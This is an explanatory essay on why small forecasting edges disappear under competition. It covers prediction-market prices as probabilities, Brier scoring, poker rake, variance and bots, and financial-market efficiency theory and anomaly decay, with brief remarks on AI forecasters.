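# Why small forecasting edges vanish under competition, and what that means for AI-assisted prediction

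## What a forecasting edge is and how it is measured

A forecasting edge is a forecaster's expected advantage over a price or over other people forecasting the same events. Poker players, fund managers and traders in prediction markets (exchanges for contracts on future events) all look for edges. So do entrants in forecasting tournaments, whose organisers score the entrants' probabilities once the outcomes are known. They now compete with AI forecasters, which are language models that research a question, usually with search tools, and put a probability on the answer. Most edges are small, and a forecaster who has one may still not make money from it.

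Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law and nothing if it fails. It trades at 50 cents, and one forecaster knows that the bill's true chance is 52%. Each contract will pay 52 cents on average, so her edge is 2 cents a contract before costs. But her buying pushes the price up. Once it reaches 52 cents, she can expect no profit from buying more, and anyone can get her estimate by looking up the price.

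A forecaster can lose an edge while the price still reflects the information behind it. The question is when this happens and whether it will continue once AI systems supply most of the forecasts.

People who read market prices often don't trade. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) identifies energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries of prediction markets on the 2026 Iran war. Such prices also appear in news reports read by people who have never placed a bet.

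### Reading a price as a probability

The market price of a contract that pays $1 doubles as the market's probability of the event. The reasoning starts from the break-even point. Somebody who puts the chance at exactly 50% expects to gain nothing by buying or selling at 50 cents. People with higher estimates buy, people with lower ones sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. (Real exchanges quote slightly different prices for buying and selling, and analysts usually take the midpoint.)

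The balancing price need not equal the traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) assumed that traders care only about expected winnings and stake their whole budget whenever their beliefs differ from the price. Under these assumptions, the average belief could lie anywhere from about 56% to 94% at a price of 75 cents, and anywhere from 25% to 75% at 50 cents.

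In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied that this result comes from the all-or-nothing staking. If traders instead value each doubling of their wealth equally, they bet more the further the price is from their own estimate, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common attitudes to risk, the price and the average belief typically differ by less than a percentage point, provided beliefs are not too spread out. The gap is widest for prices near zero or $1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's argument is the more convincing one, because few people stake everything they have when the price is one point away from their own estimate.

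An average belief can still be wrong, so the more useful test is calibration, which means checking, for example, whether about 70% of the contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, checked this for 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange, and found that win rates follow prices fairly well. But buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern, which also appears in racetrack betting, the favourite–longshot bias.

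The measured size of the favorite–longshot bias depends on how contracts are counted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket lost 19.3 cents per dollar. Giving every contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6.3 cents, and first grouping related contracts by event turned it into a gain of 4.1 cents.

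The accuracy of a market price also depends on the subject of the contract. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, estimated that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and about 69% of the time in weather. The 14-point gap in politics would be a very large edge for anyone who could count on it. But many political contracts depend on the same few elections, so millions of trades can reflect only a few independent outcomes. Le attributes roughly half of the variation across topics, horizons and trade sizes to estimation noise. A market price is a good first estimate of a probability, but it has known faults whose size is hard to measure.

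### Scoring a forecast

Without a price to bet against, a forecaster's edge has to show up in a score. The standard one comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would score well instead of what they believed. The Brier score is a penalty, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better. (Brier himself added up the penalties for rain and for no rain, which doubles every number. The figures here use the single-outcome scale, from 0 to 1, unless stated otherwise.)

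To see why the square matters, take a forecaster who believes that the chance is p and announces r. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the event, which her report cannot change. The second is the squared difference between the probability she reports and the one she believes, so it is zero only if she reports honestly. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory and several other examples, including the logarithmic score.

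Plausible alternatives fail this test. Suppose an organiser penalised forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes an event has a 52% chance would then do best by reporting 100%, because her expected penalty would be 0.48, compared with about 0.50 for reporting 52%.

The formula also shows why scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, a point that Gneiting and Raftery stress. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A worse forecaster who says 10% for events with a 5% chance scores 0.05 on average, which looks five times better. So an edge over other forecasters means an expected difference in score *on the same questions*.

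### Fifty-two against fifty

Back to the bill at 50 cents. The forecaster who knows the true chance buys one contract, and either gains 50 cents (probability 0.52) or loses 50 cents (probability 0.48). Her expected profit is

0.52 × 50 − 0.48 × 50 = 2 cents.

The standard deviation, a measure of how far single results typically stray from that average, is √(0.52 × 0.48) dollars, or about 50 cents. The noise in one bet is therefore 25 times the edge. Over n independent bets of the same kind the expected profit grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, so the edge does emerge in the end. A common threshold for telling skill from luck is a result two standard errors from zero. Her expected profit gets there when

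0.02 × √n / 0.50 = 2, which gives n = 2,500.

At one bet a day, 2,500 bets would take nearly seven years, and they give her only about an even chance of clearing the threshold, since half the time her luck will be worse than average. After 100 bets she expects to be $2 up, with a standard deviation of $5, and about three times in ten she will be behind.

Her forecasts can instead be scored by their squared error, where lower is better. The market price amounts to a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the bill passes. Her 52% forecast scores 0.2304 if the bill passes and 0.2704 if it fails. She beats the price by 0.0196 on 52% of such questions and trails it by 0.0204 on the other 48%. Her average advantage is 0.0004, or 0.02 squared, and its standard deviation on a single question is about 0.02. Her average advantage over n questions is expected to be two standard errors above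 zero when 0.0004 × √n / 0.02 = 2, which gives n = 10,000.

Her average advantage grows with the square of her disagreement with the market because it is the product of two factors, each proportional to that disagreement. The first is how much the gap between her score and the market's changes with the outcome, which is 0.04. The second is how far the true pass rate lies above her break-even point, midway between the two forecasts. She outscores the market on average only if such bills pass more than 51% of the time, and they pass 52% of the time, so the second factor is 0.01. Multiplying the two gives an advantage of 0.0004. Halving the disagreement would halve both factors and cut the advantage to a quarter.

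A bettor escapes the first factor, because a contract pays a full dollar however slight the disagreement behind the purchase. Her break-even point is also lower, at 50%, so the truth clears it by two points instead of one. Half the margin takes four times the evidence, which is the whole difference between 2,500 and 10,000. The ratio holds at other sizes of edge:

| True chance, at a price of 50 cents | Expected profit per contract | Bets to reach two standard errors | Brier advantage | Questions to reach two standard errors |
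|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 cent | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 40,000 |
| 52% | 2 cents | 2,500 | 0.0004 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 5 cents | 400 | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 10 cents | 100 | 0.0100 | 400 |

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact relation between the two measures. If a bettor stakes in proportion to her disagreement with the price, her profit equals her score advantage plus the squared disagreement, ignoring fees and the effect of her own trades on the price. In the example, she disagrees with the price by 0.02 and would buy 0.04 of a contract, for an expected profit of $0.0008. Half of that is her score advantage of 0.0004, and the other half is the squared disagreement, which is also 0.0004.

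A forecaster can make money on average even when her forecasts are less accurate than the market price. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 50 cents, the event's true chance is 60%, and she forecasts 90%, her expected Brier score is worse than the price's. But she still buys the contract and makes 10 cents on average. Her bet is profitable because the true chance and her forecast are both above the price, but to get a better expected score she would need a forecast closer to the true chance than the price is.

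Real accuracy edges over market prices are larger than the 0.0004 in the example, but not very large. Gu and colleagues tested AI forecasters on events from Kalshi and Polymarket, and the strongest beat the market price by 0.003 to 0.008 in average Brier score. The 95% confidence interval for one of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was 0.0003 to 0.0067. A test this imprecise could not detect an edge of 0.0004.

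### Where the winnings come from

An edge is worth only what somebody else can be made to pay for it, and the payer differs from one setting to another.

In poker and prediction markets, a player's winnings come from the other players. On Kalshi, when one trader pays 32 cents for the Yes side of a contract, another pays 68 cents for the No side, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Before fees, the gains and losses add up to zero. The forecaster's expected gain of 2 cents on the bill is therefore the seller's expected loss, even if the seller doesn't know it. Fees make the players lose money as a group. A poker room takes a rake, which is a share of each pot or entry fee, and a prediction market may charge for each trade.

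Before fees, the money that longshot buyers lose goes to the traders on the other side. This is consistent with the average return of about −20% that Bürgi and colleagues report on Kalshi contracts, a loss far larger than fees could explain. Their average is so low because it gives a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one. A third of the prices in their data were 10 cents or less, and these cheap contracts lose a large fraction of very little money.

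Stock markets differ because companies earn profits, so all shareholders can get richer together, but they can't all beat the average. Suppose the market returns 8% in a year. Passive investors, who hold every stock in proportion to its market value, earn 8% before costs. Active investors own the rest of the market, which contains the same mix of stocks, so together they also earn 8% before costs. If one active fund manager makes 10%, other active investors must fall short of 8% by as many dollars as that manager exceeds it. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average dollar earns less than the average passive dollar.

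Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, points out that this holds only for a fixed set of shares. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers add and drop members. Even a passive fund must then trade to keep its proportions, and it may buy from active investors at high prices and sell to them at low ones. Active investors as a group can therefore come out somewhat ahead before costs. Pedersen is a principal at the investment firm AQR and has an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound. He treats the size of the gain as an empirical question and expects it to be modest. For one manager trying to beat the rest, the contest is still close to zero-sum.

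Entrants in a forecasting tournament do not trade against each other. The organiser sets a prize or publishes a ranking, often by peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. An entrant who forecasts well takes no money from the others' stakes, and everyone's Brier score can improve at once. But entrants still compete for first place, so if they all improve by the same amount, the public gets better forecasts and the same entrants win the prize money.

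## Poker: how fees, luck and stronger opponents use up a small advantage

Poker shows clearly how a small edge disappears, because the fee is public and researchers have records of hundreds of millions of results. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game, two players have to bet before each hand begins, and the larger of these bets is the big blind. Players measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). Someone who wins $20 over 400 hands at a table with a $2 big blind has won 10 big blinds, or 2.5 bb/100.

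### What the house takes

After the house takes its rake, each player is left with

net win rate = edge over the other players − rake.

The rake is often the larger of the two. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2014), in *Beyond Chance?*, analysed 76.9 million hands from one large site, covering twelve months from October 2009 and three levels of stakes. The site took 5% of every pot that went beyond the first round of betting, up to a fixed maximum in dollars. Dividing the players' average loss by the average number of hands they played gives the rake:

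| Big blind | Average rake per player (bb/100) | In dollars per 100 hands | Net win rate with an edge of 5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 9.4 | $2.34 | −4.4 |
| $2 | 5.1 | $10.24 | −0.1 |
| $10 | 1.8 | $18.43 | +3.2 |

An edge of 5 bb/100 is good. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, and the top tenth beat their opponents by 5.1 bb/100 in the next six. At the cheapest tables, that would not have covered the average rake. Good players pay somewhat less than the average because they enter fewer pots, and sites refund part of the rake to regular customers. Still, 37.5% of all players would have finished the year ahead without the rake and only 32% did with it, so the rake wiped out the winnings of about one in seven of those who would have finished ahead.

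The rake is largest relative to the stakes in small games because it is capped in dollars. According to old figures in The Hendon Mob's *What’s the rake in big blinds at each level?*, PokerStars took at most $2.80 (2.8 big blinds) from a pot at tables with a $1 big blind, and at most $3 (0.06 big blinds) at tables with a $50 big blind.

Low-stakes games are still expensive. *Table & Site Selection*, a guide by the coaching firm Nachos Poker, puts the PokerStars rake at 70.2 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) for a whole table with a 25-cent big blind, or nearly 12 per player at a six-player table. At even smaller stakes, *Good Poker Win-Rates on PokerStars (2026)* (2024), a guide by the professional BlackRain79, rates a win rate of 3 bb/100 as good and 5 as great. If the rake there is also about 12 per player, a player who keeps 3 is beating the table by 15 before the rake, and the house takes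 four fifths of her edge.

Taxes can take much of what remains. The personal-finance site Moneywise describes a US tax change that lets gamblers deduct only 90% of their losses from their winnings. A player who wins $100,000 in some sessions and loses $95,000 in others has made $5,000 but owes tax on $14,500.

### How long luck can hide an edge

Suppose a player nets 2 bb/100 after the rake, and that her results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 90 big blinds. (This is realistic. The simulations by Potter van Loon and colleagues imply about 86.) After n blocks of 100 hands she expects to be 2n big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of 90√n. She reaches two standard errors, the threshold that took the bill forecaster 2,500 bets, when

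2n = 2 × 90√n, which gives √n = 90 and n = 8,100.

That is 810,000 hands. At 70 hands an hour, playing them would take nearly six years full-time at one table, or about a year and a half at four tables at once. Of the 611,484 accounts in the online data, the busiest played about 765,000 hands in the year, and 59% played fewer than 100.

The rake also makes an edge harder to detect, because halving a win rate quadruples the number of hands needed. If this player beats her opponents by 7 bb/100 and pays 5 bb/100 in rake, her edge over them should reach two standard errors after about 66,000 hands, while her profit of 2 bb/100 should take about twelve times as many hands.

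A poker player can't easily tell a bad run from a bad strategy. In *Variance*, the professional player Phil Galfond estimates that a year of regular casino play is about 25,000 hands, and that someone who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands has about a 13% chance of a losing year. For someone who wins 2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90, the chance is about 36%.

Potter van Loon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that skill outweighs luck after about 1,500 hands. They took the best and worst 1% of players from the first six months, drew hands at random from each group's later results, and found that the better group was ahead three times in four after 1,471 hands. But the groups' win rates differed by 21.2 bb/100, more than ten times the win rate in the example, and being ahead three times in four is a much weaker test than two standard errors. Comparing the best and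 worst tenths instead raised the number to 6,512 hands.

Their data do show that skill persists. Of the players ranked in the top tenth by a measure that allows for luck and the number of hands played, 20.7% stayed there for the next six months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But one player's past performance explained only 4.9% of the variation in later performance, because most individuals hadn't played enough for their skill to show. Pooling the players into 100 groups, which averaged about 2.1 million hands in the first period and 1.0 million in the second, raised that figure to 80%.

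The most quoted evidence that good poker players make money comes from tournaments, in which everyone pays to enter and the last survivors share the prizes. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, a festival of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas. They classed 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled, based on earlier rankings and results. A list drawn up afterwards would have included people who were merely lucky. The 720 earned 30.5% on their entry fees, and everyone else lost 15.6%. The organisers kept 7.5% on average, so the skilled players beat the average return by 38 points and lost 7.5 of those points to fees.

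The skilled group's 30.5% return depended heavily on one tournament, the Main Event, whose winner received nearly $9 million. Almost three quarters of the group's profit came from that tournament, and without it their return was 9.8%. Previous winners of World Series tournaments, one of the six overlapping groups that counted as skilled, lost 14.3%.

Levitt and Miles call the gap in returns highly significant, but the prizes they report vary enough to warrant more caution. The 720 skilled players made an average profit of about $15,000 each, and their prize money had a standard deviation of about $287,000. By a rough calculation, that average profit was only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The online data are better evidence that skill pays, and they suggest much smaller margins.

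### The same player at different tables

A poker player's edge also depends on the skill of the other players. *The Effect of Skilled Gamblers on the Success of Less Skilled Gamblers* (Turner and Fritz, 2001) isolated this factor by simulating 100,000 hands between computer players with fixed strategies. With a 5% rake, ten identical players of average skill lost 2.69% of the money they bet. When two highly skilled players replaced two of them, the other eight lost 3.1% and the skilled players gained 1.35%. With eight skilled players at the table, the two average players lost 7%.

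The skilled players' returns also fell as more of them joined. They made money only while most of their opponents were weaker, and at a table of ten equally skilled players each would lose the rake. But the average player and his copies gained 1.6% against one opponent who played far too many hands and another who played far too few. His return ranged from that gain to a loss of 7%, though he played the same way throughout.

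The exact percentages may not hold in real games, because real players learn, quit or look for easier games, and the simulation didn't cap the rake. But Turner and Fritz, who write about problem gambling, draw the useful conclusion that a player can be right to think he is better than average and still lose steadily, because he has to beat both the house and the few players who are better than he is.

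### When the weak players leave

Suppose six people play, each paying a rake of 5 bb/100. Five are equally good regulars, and the sixth loses 40 bb/100 to them. Each regular wins 8 bb/100 and keeps 3 after the rake. The weak player has to lose 25 bb/100 to the regulars, on top of his own rake, for them to break even. If another equally good regular takes his seat, nobody has an edge and all six lose 5 bb/100. *Variance*, a column in the poker magazine Card Player, describes a good player who has a great win rate with three weak opponents at the table, a small one with one, and loses the rake with none.

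Good players therefore compete for weak opponents as well as against each other. A commenter on *Luck vs. skill in poker*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, had assessed the roles of luck and skill in poker for the government in a court case. He pointed out that everyone wants a game in which they are one of the two best players, which can't work for everyone.

A winning player also needs weak players to keep coming back, and losing discourages them. Potter van Loon and colleagues found that, among their established players, those who played fewer than 100 hands in the second half of the year lost 79.9 bb/100 on average, while the rest lost 4.6. This is partly because losing makes players stop, since someone who runs out of money after a few bad hands can't win it back. When losers leave sooner than winners, the remaining opponents are tougher.

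Luck slows the process down. In the simulated comparisons between the best and worst 1% of players, the worst were ahead 43% of the time after 100 hands. This randomness makes it hard for professionals to prove they have an edge and for amateurs to notice they lack one, so amateurs keep playing and lose more.

Poker sites have tried to make weak players' money last. PokerStars used to refund much of the rake to its busiest customers, who were mostly professionals. Card Player's *PokerStars Announces VIP Program Changes* reported that the company would cap these refunds at 30% and restrict software that displays statistics on opponents during play. The top tier's refund had been 63%, according to a later account in Card Player, and for 2016 the company lowered it to 45% instead of 30%. At the middle stakes in the table, where the rake is 5.1 bb/100, going from 63% to 30% costs a player 1.7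 bb/100, which is most of a 2 bb/100 win rate.

PokerStars defended the cuts in its *Statement on Montreal player meeting* (2016), issued after talks with three professionals. It called recreational players "the lifeblood of any poker economy" and said that players' money was lasting longer and net deposits were up. It published no figures and had an interest in the result. PokerStars later replaced refunds based on volume with rewards that also depended on net deposits, according to Loyalty360's *PokerStars Evolves Customer Loyalty Rewards Program*. A professional who lives on her winnings withdraws more than she deposits, so such a formula favours her opponents.

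### Bots, solvers and the decline of online poker

Strong opponents also include bots, programs that play without human help. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024) traced some of the best to a group of Russian students, whose program beat entries from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta at contests in 2012 and 2013. The students ran it with a few friends, then licensed it for a share of the winnings, and eventually sold it to anyone who would pay. Human players complained that the games were hopeless, and Morgan Stanley analysts called bots an existential problem for poker.

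Bots can make a lot of money. *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, by SEON, a company that sells fraud detection, describes records that leaked from one bot ring in 2020. The records showed $3 million in winnings from 60,000 sessions, plus $675,000 in rake that the sites refunded as loyalty payments, which made up almost a fifth of the ring's income.

Bloomberg found that some private poker clubs invited bots in to keep tables busy, because customers don't play when they see empty tables. The bots bring in rake for the club for a while, but they also speed up the losses of the weaker players, whose money covers the rake and the winners' profits.

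The largest documented blow to online poker came from US law, not from bots. Levitt and Miles report that Americans were spending an estimated $6 billion a year on the game despite a 2006 law that barred banks from handling payments to gambling sites. In 2011 the authorities indicted executives of the three leading sites that still accepted Americans, and those sites then turned American players away. The Russian students' bot became known through the contests only in the following two years.

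Commercial decisions also played a part. PokerStars has pulled out of several countries, including Poland and Peru, and *PokerStars Announces Withdrawal from Poland Amid Strategic Shift* attributes this to a review of where the company could grow. Tournament Poker Edge, a website for serious players, rejects the operators' complaint that professionals drained the games and instead blames scandals, government restrictions and higher rake at low stakes. Both the operators and the site's readers have an interest in blaming someone else, but the rake figures above support the site's claim about higher rake.

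Online poker has survived. Poker sites took in about €2.8 billion (about $3.7 billion at the time) in 2013, by an industry estimate that Potter van Loon and colleagues cite, and Bloomberg put their revenue at around $3 billion a year in 2024. If the two estimates cover the same thing, revenue fell by roughly 40% after inflation. GeoComply, another fraud-detection vendor, describes regulated poker as growing again in 2026 on its page *Online Poker Integrity Solutions*. Bots may well have caused part of the decline, but we can't use these totals to separate their effect from the effects of the law or the operators' decisions.

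Solvers affect a different group, the good players. A solver is a program that calculates a strategy opponents cannot exploit. In a two-player game, someone who follows such a strategy perfectly can't lose on average before the rake, whoever the opponent is. Two people who have both mastered it have no edge over each other, and both lose the rake. (The guarantee doesn't extend to tables with more players, though study with a solver helps there too.)

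Anyone can buy a solver, so any advantage the first users had should shrink as others catch up. Turner and Fritz cite an older example from horse racing. The writer Andrew Beyer said his speed figures, which compare horses' past times, had become less profitable only because so many other bettors had discovered them.

How far solvers have reduced win rates is hard to say, since few comparable records exist from before and after. The sites' rules give some indirect evidence that the tools are powerful. RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* bans solver advice during play, along with programs that help users find good tables and the bulk collection of other people's hands. (Potter van Loon and colleagues bought their data from a company that collected hands in this way, and many of its customers were players studying their opponents.)

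Another site, GGPoker, forbids even paper charts, according to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*. *GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters* reports that the site works with GTO Wizard, a solver company, to catch offenders. But players can still study with a solver between sessions and remember what they learn, so even perfect enforcement would not bring back the old edge.

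### How far the comparison with forecasting goes

A trader in a prediction market has the same problem as a poker player. She needs to beat the other traders by more than the fees, and her edge shrinks as better traders arrive. The newsletter How Gambling Works argues that the market also depends on people who lose.

Forecasters usually have to wait longer than poker players to find out whether they are any good. A professional poker player can play 810,000 hands in under two years, while many forecasting questions take months to resolve and a forecaster may answer only a few hundred a year. Poker players can also calculate the exact odds of drawing a card, but forecasters have to estimate the odds of an event and may misjudge how uncertain they should be.

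Edges also disappear differently in poker than in markets. A poker player who loses a pot can make the same mistake on the next hand, and the winner can keep profiting from it until the loser improves, runs out of money or leaves. In a market, buying an underpriced contract raises its price, so a trader who profits from the mistake also removes it.

The most important difference between poker and prediction markets is how they affect people who don't take part. A poker hand gives outsiders no useful information, because the cards are random. If a table breaks up because its weak players have left, only the regulars and the house lose income, but when a prediction market empties for the same reason, shipping companies and newspaper readers lose a price they were using as a forecast.

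## Financial markets: how competition puts information into prices, and why it stops short

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn more than a fair reward for risk. The hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what counts as available. The weak form covers only past prices and implies that studying price charts gives traders no advantage. The semi-strong form covers everything public, including company accounts and the news. The strong form covers private information too, so even a director who knew about a takeover in advance couldn't profit from buying the shares. Few economists defend the strong form, and most of the dispute is about the semi-strong one.

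An efficient price can still turn out badly wrong. A share may trade at $100 even though the company goes bankrupt a year later. The efficient-market hypothesis rules out only errors that somebody could have predicted from the information available at the time.

Competition among traders is supposed to remove predictable errors in prices. Suppose a share trades at $100, and anyone who studies the company closely will conclude that it is worth $103. Several traders do, and each has enough money for 1,000 shares. Each trader's purchase raises the price by 50 cents for the next buyer. The first trader pays $100 a share and expects to gain $3,000. The second has the same information but pays $100.50 and expects to gain $2,500. The sixth expects to gain only $500, and the seventh finds the price at $103 and has no reason to buy.

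The seventh trader's research was as good as anyone's, but it earned her nothing. She could have skipped it and learned the answer from the price. If everyone reasoned this way, though, nobody would do the research and the price would stay at $100.

### Why research has to pay

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built a model around this problem. Traders can buy a risky asset whose payoff is

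u = θ + ε.

A trader can pay c for research that reveals θ, the signal, but nobody can learn ε in advance. The quality of the signal, n, is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so when n = 1 the signal explains half of the variance in the payoff.

All traders start out alike, and each decides whether to pay for the signal. Those who pay buy more of the asset when θ is high, which pushes up the price. The rest know from experience how prices and payoffs tend to move together, so they can infer something about θ from the price without paying. They can't infer θ exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and they don't observe it. A high price may mean that the informed traders have good news, or only that little of the asset is for sale.

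As more traders pay for the signal, it accounts for more of the movement in the price, so everyone else can learn more from the price without paying. This shrinks the advantage of being informed. In equilibrium, that advantage is worth exactly c, the cost of the signal, and traders are indifferent between paying and not paying.

This condition determines price informativeness. Let ρ² be the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals. An informed trader is still uncertain about ε, while an uninformed trader is uncertain about ε and about the rest of θ. The uninformed trader therefore faces a variance 1 + n(1 − ρ²) times as large. Grossman and Stiglitz assume a standard form of risk aversion, with strength a, under which the signal is worth buying as long as this ratio exceeds exp(2ac). Traders go on buying it until

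1 + n(1 − ρ²) = exp(2ac), which gives 1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1)/n.

The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the signal that is missing from the price. It depends on ac, which compares the cost of the signal with the trader's tolerance for risk. If 1/a is $100,000, for example, a trader would just about accept a coin toss that wins her $100,000 or loses her $50,000. For such traders, and with n = 1, the formula gives:

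| Cost of the signal | ac | Share of the signal missing from the price |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.3 | 82% |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 22% |
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 2% |
| $100 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

If the signal costs more than about $34,700, nobody buys it, and the market price contains no information about it. If the signal is cheap enough, everyone buys it. The formula then no longer applies, and cutting the cost further doesn't make the market price more informative.

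Between these limits, cheaper information improves the price without making the informed traders any better off than the uninformed. When the cost falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the value of their edge falls from $10,000 to $1,000 as well. (In some later models, cheap data can make prices worse.)

In this model, adding noise leaves the price just as informative. The extra noise at first makes the signal more valuable, so more traders buy it, and their trading exactly offsets the noise. But the market breaks down if there is no noise at all. Anyone could then work out θ from the price, so informed traders would stop paying for the signal. Once they had all stopped, the price would reveal nothing about θ, and buying the signal would become profitable again.

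Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for one kind of risk aversion and normally distributed payoffs, so the percentages are illustrative. Their main objection to the efficient market hypothesis is more general. The economist Eugene Fama had written that "at any time prices fully reflect all available information", and they replied that if this were true, nobody would pay to gather the information.

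### Why anyone takes the other side

Informed traders also need someone to trade with, and a rational person should hesitate before volunteering. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved this in what economists now call the no-trade theorem. It applies to risk-averse traders who have already made all the exchanges they want for other reasons, such as insurance, and who agree on how to interpret evidence. If such people then receive private information, they will not trade on it, provided that it is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

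Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet. In a lightly adapted version, a buyer wins $1 from a seller if an event happens and pays $1 if it doesn't. There are five possible situations, and each person's private information narrows them down:

| Situation | Probability of the situation | Chance of the event | Buyer knows it is | Seller knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
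| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true situation is 3. The buyer knows only that it is 3 or 4, and so gives the event a two-thirds chance. The seller knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so gives the event a one-third chance. Each expects to win two times in three, so both want to bet.

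But each should ask when the other would agree. The buyer would refuse in situation 5 because she would know that the event is unlikely. A seller who knows only that the situation is 4 or 5 would therefore find a willing buyer only in situation 4, where he would probably lose, so he should refuse too. The buyer in situation 3 can work out that the seller would refuse in situation 4, so if he accepts, the situation must be 3 and her chance is only 50%. The seller can reason in the same way, starting from situation 1. Both now see an even bet, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it.

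In Milgrom and Stokey's model, once traders receive their private information, the price can jump without any trades to a level that reveals everything they know. Nobody then earns a trading profit to pay for the research.

Real markets have plenty of trade, so some traders must have other motives or reason less carefully. Economists call them noise traders. Theorists hypothesised their existence (Dow and Gorton, 2006, *Noise Traders*), and real examples are easy to find. A pension fund sells shares because it has pensions to pay, and somebody buys a 5-cent contract on Kalshi because it is fun to own. Other noise traders wrongly believe they are informed. The random supply in Grossman and Stiglitz's model can represent all of them.

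Noise traders lose money to informed traders, much as weak poker players lose to strong ones, but noise traders' losses also pay for the research that is reflected in prices.

### What happens to an edge after publication

The best evidence on how edges fade comes from anomalies, company characteristics that have predicted stock returns. For example, the stocks of companies that issue many new shares have tended to do worse afterwards. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the worst fifth, betting that their prices would fall. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the periods the original studies covered. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower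 between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

Separating the two dates helps distinguish luck from competition. Researchers who search enough data will find some accidental patterns, which should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, even if nobody reads about them. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the other 32 points to traders who had learned from the research. After publication, trading in the affected stocks also increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the stocks that were bad bets according to the research.

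Newer data are even less encouraging for anyone who wants to use these predictors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 of them and found these median monthly returns, before trading costs:

| | All stocks | Roughly the 3,000 largest stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

For portfolios drawn from all stocks, even modest trading costs of about 0.2% a month would wipe out the recent median return. Among larger stocks, the best predictor still earned 0.66% a month after 2005. But the returns of the 200 predictors varied hardly more than they would have by chance, and after adjusting for luck, Chen and Welch estimate the best one's return at 0.06%. They conclude that the anomalies were real and that investors' trading has since eliminated them.

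Falling returns don't prove that competition caused the fall. As *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out, the same pattern can come from chance or from changes in risk, trading costs or the sample of companies.

Publication may not have set off the competition, either. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios, without using theory, for those that would have predicted returns during the periods that published studies covered. After those periods, the ratios they found kept 51% of their returns, and the published predictors kept 53%. If traders were learning mainly from journals, the published predictors should have lost more. In another test, allowing for a general drop in returns after 2004 removed the decline at the end of the sample for most published predictors, although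 the estimate was imprecise. Computing and trading had become much cheaper by then, which could have eroded many patterns at once.

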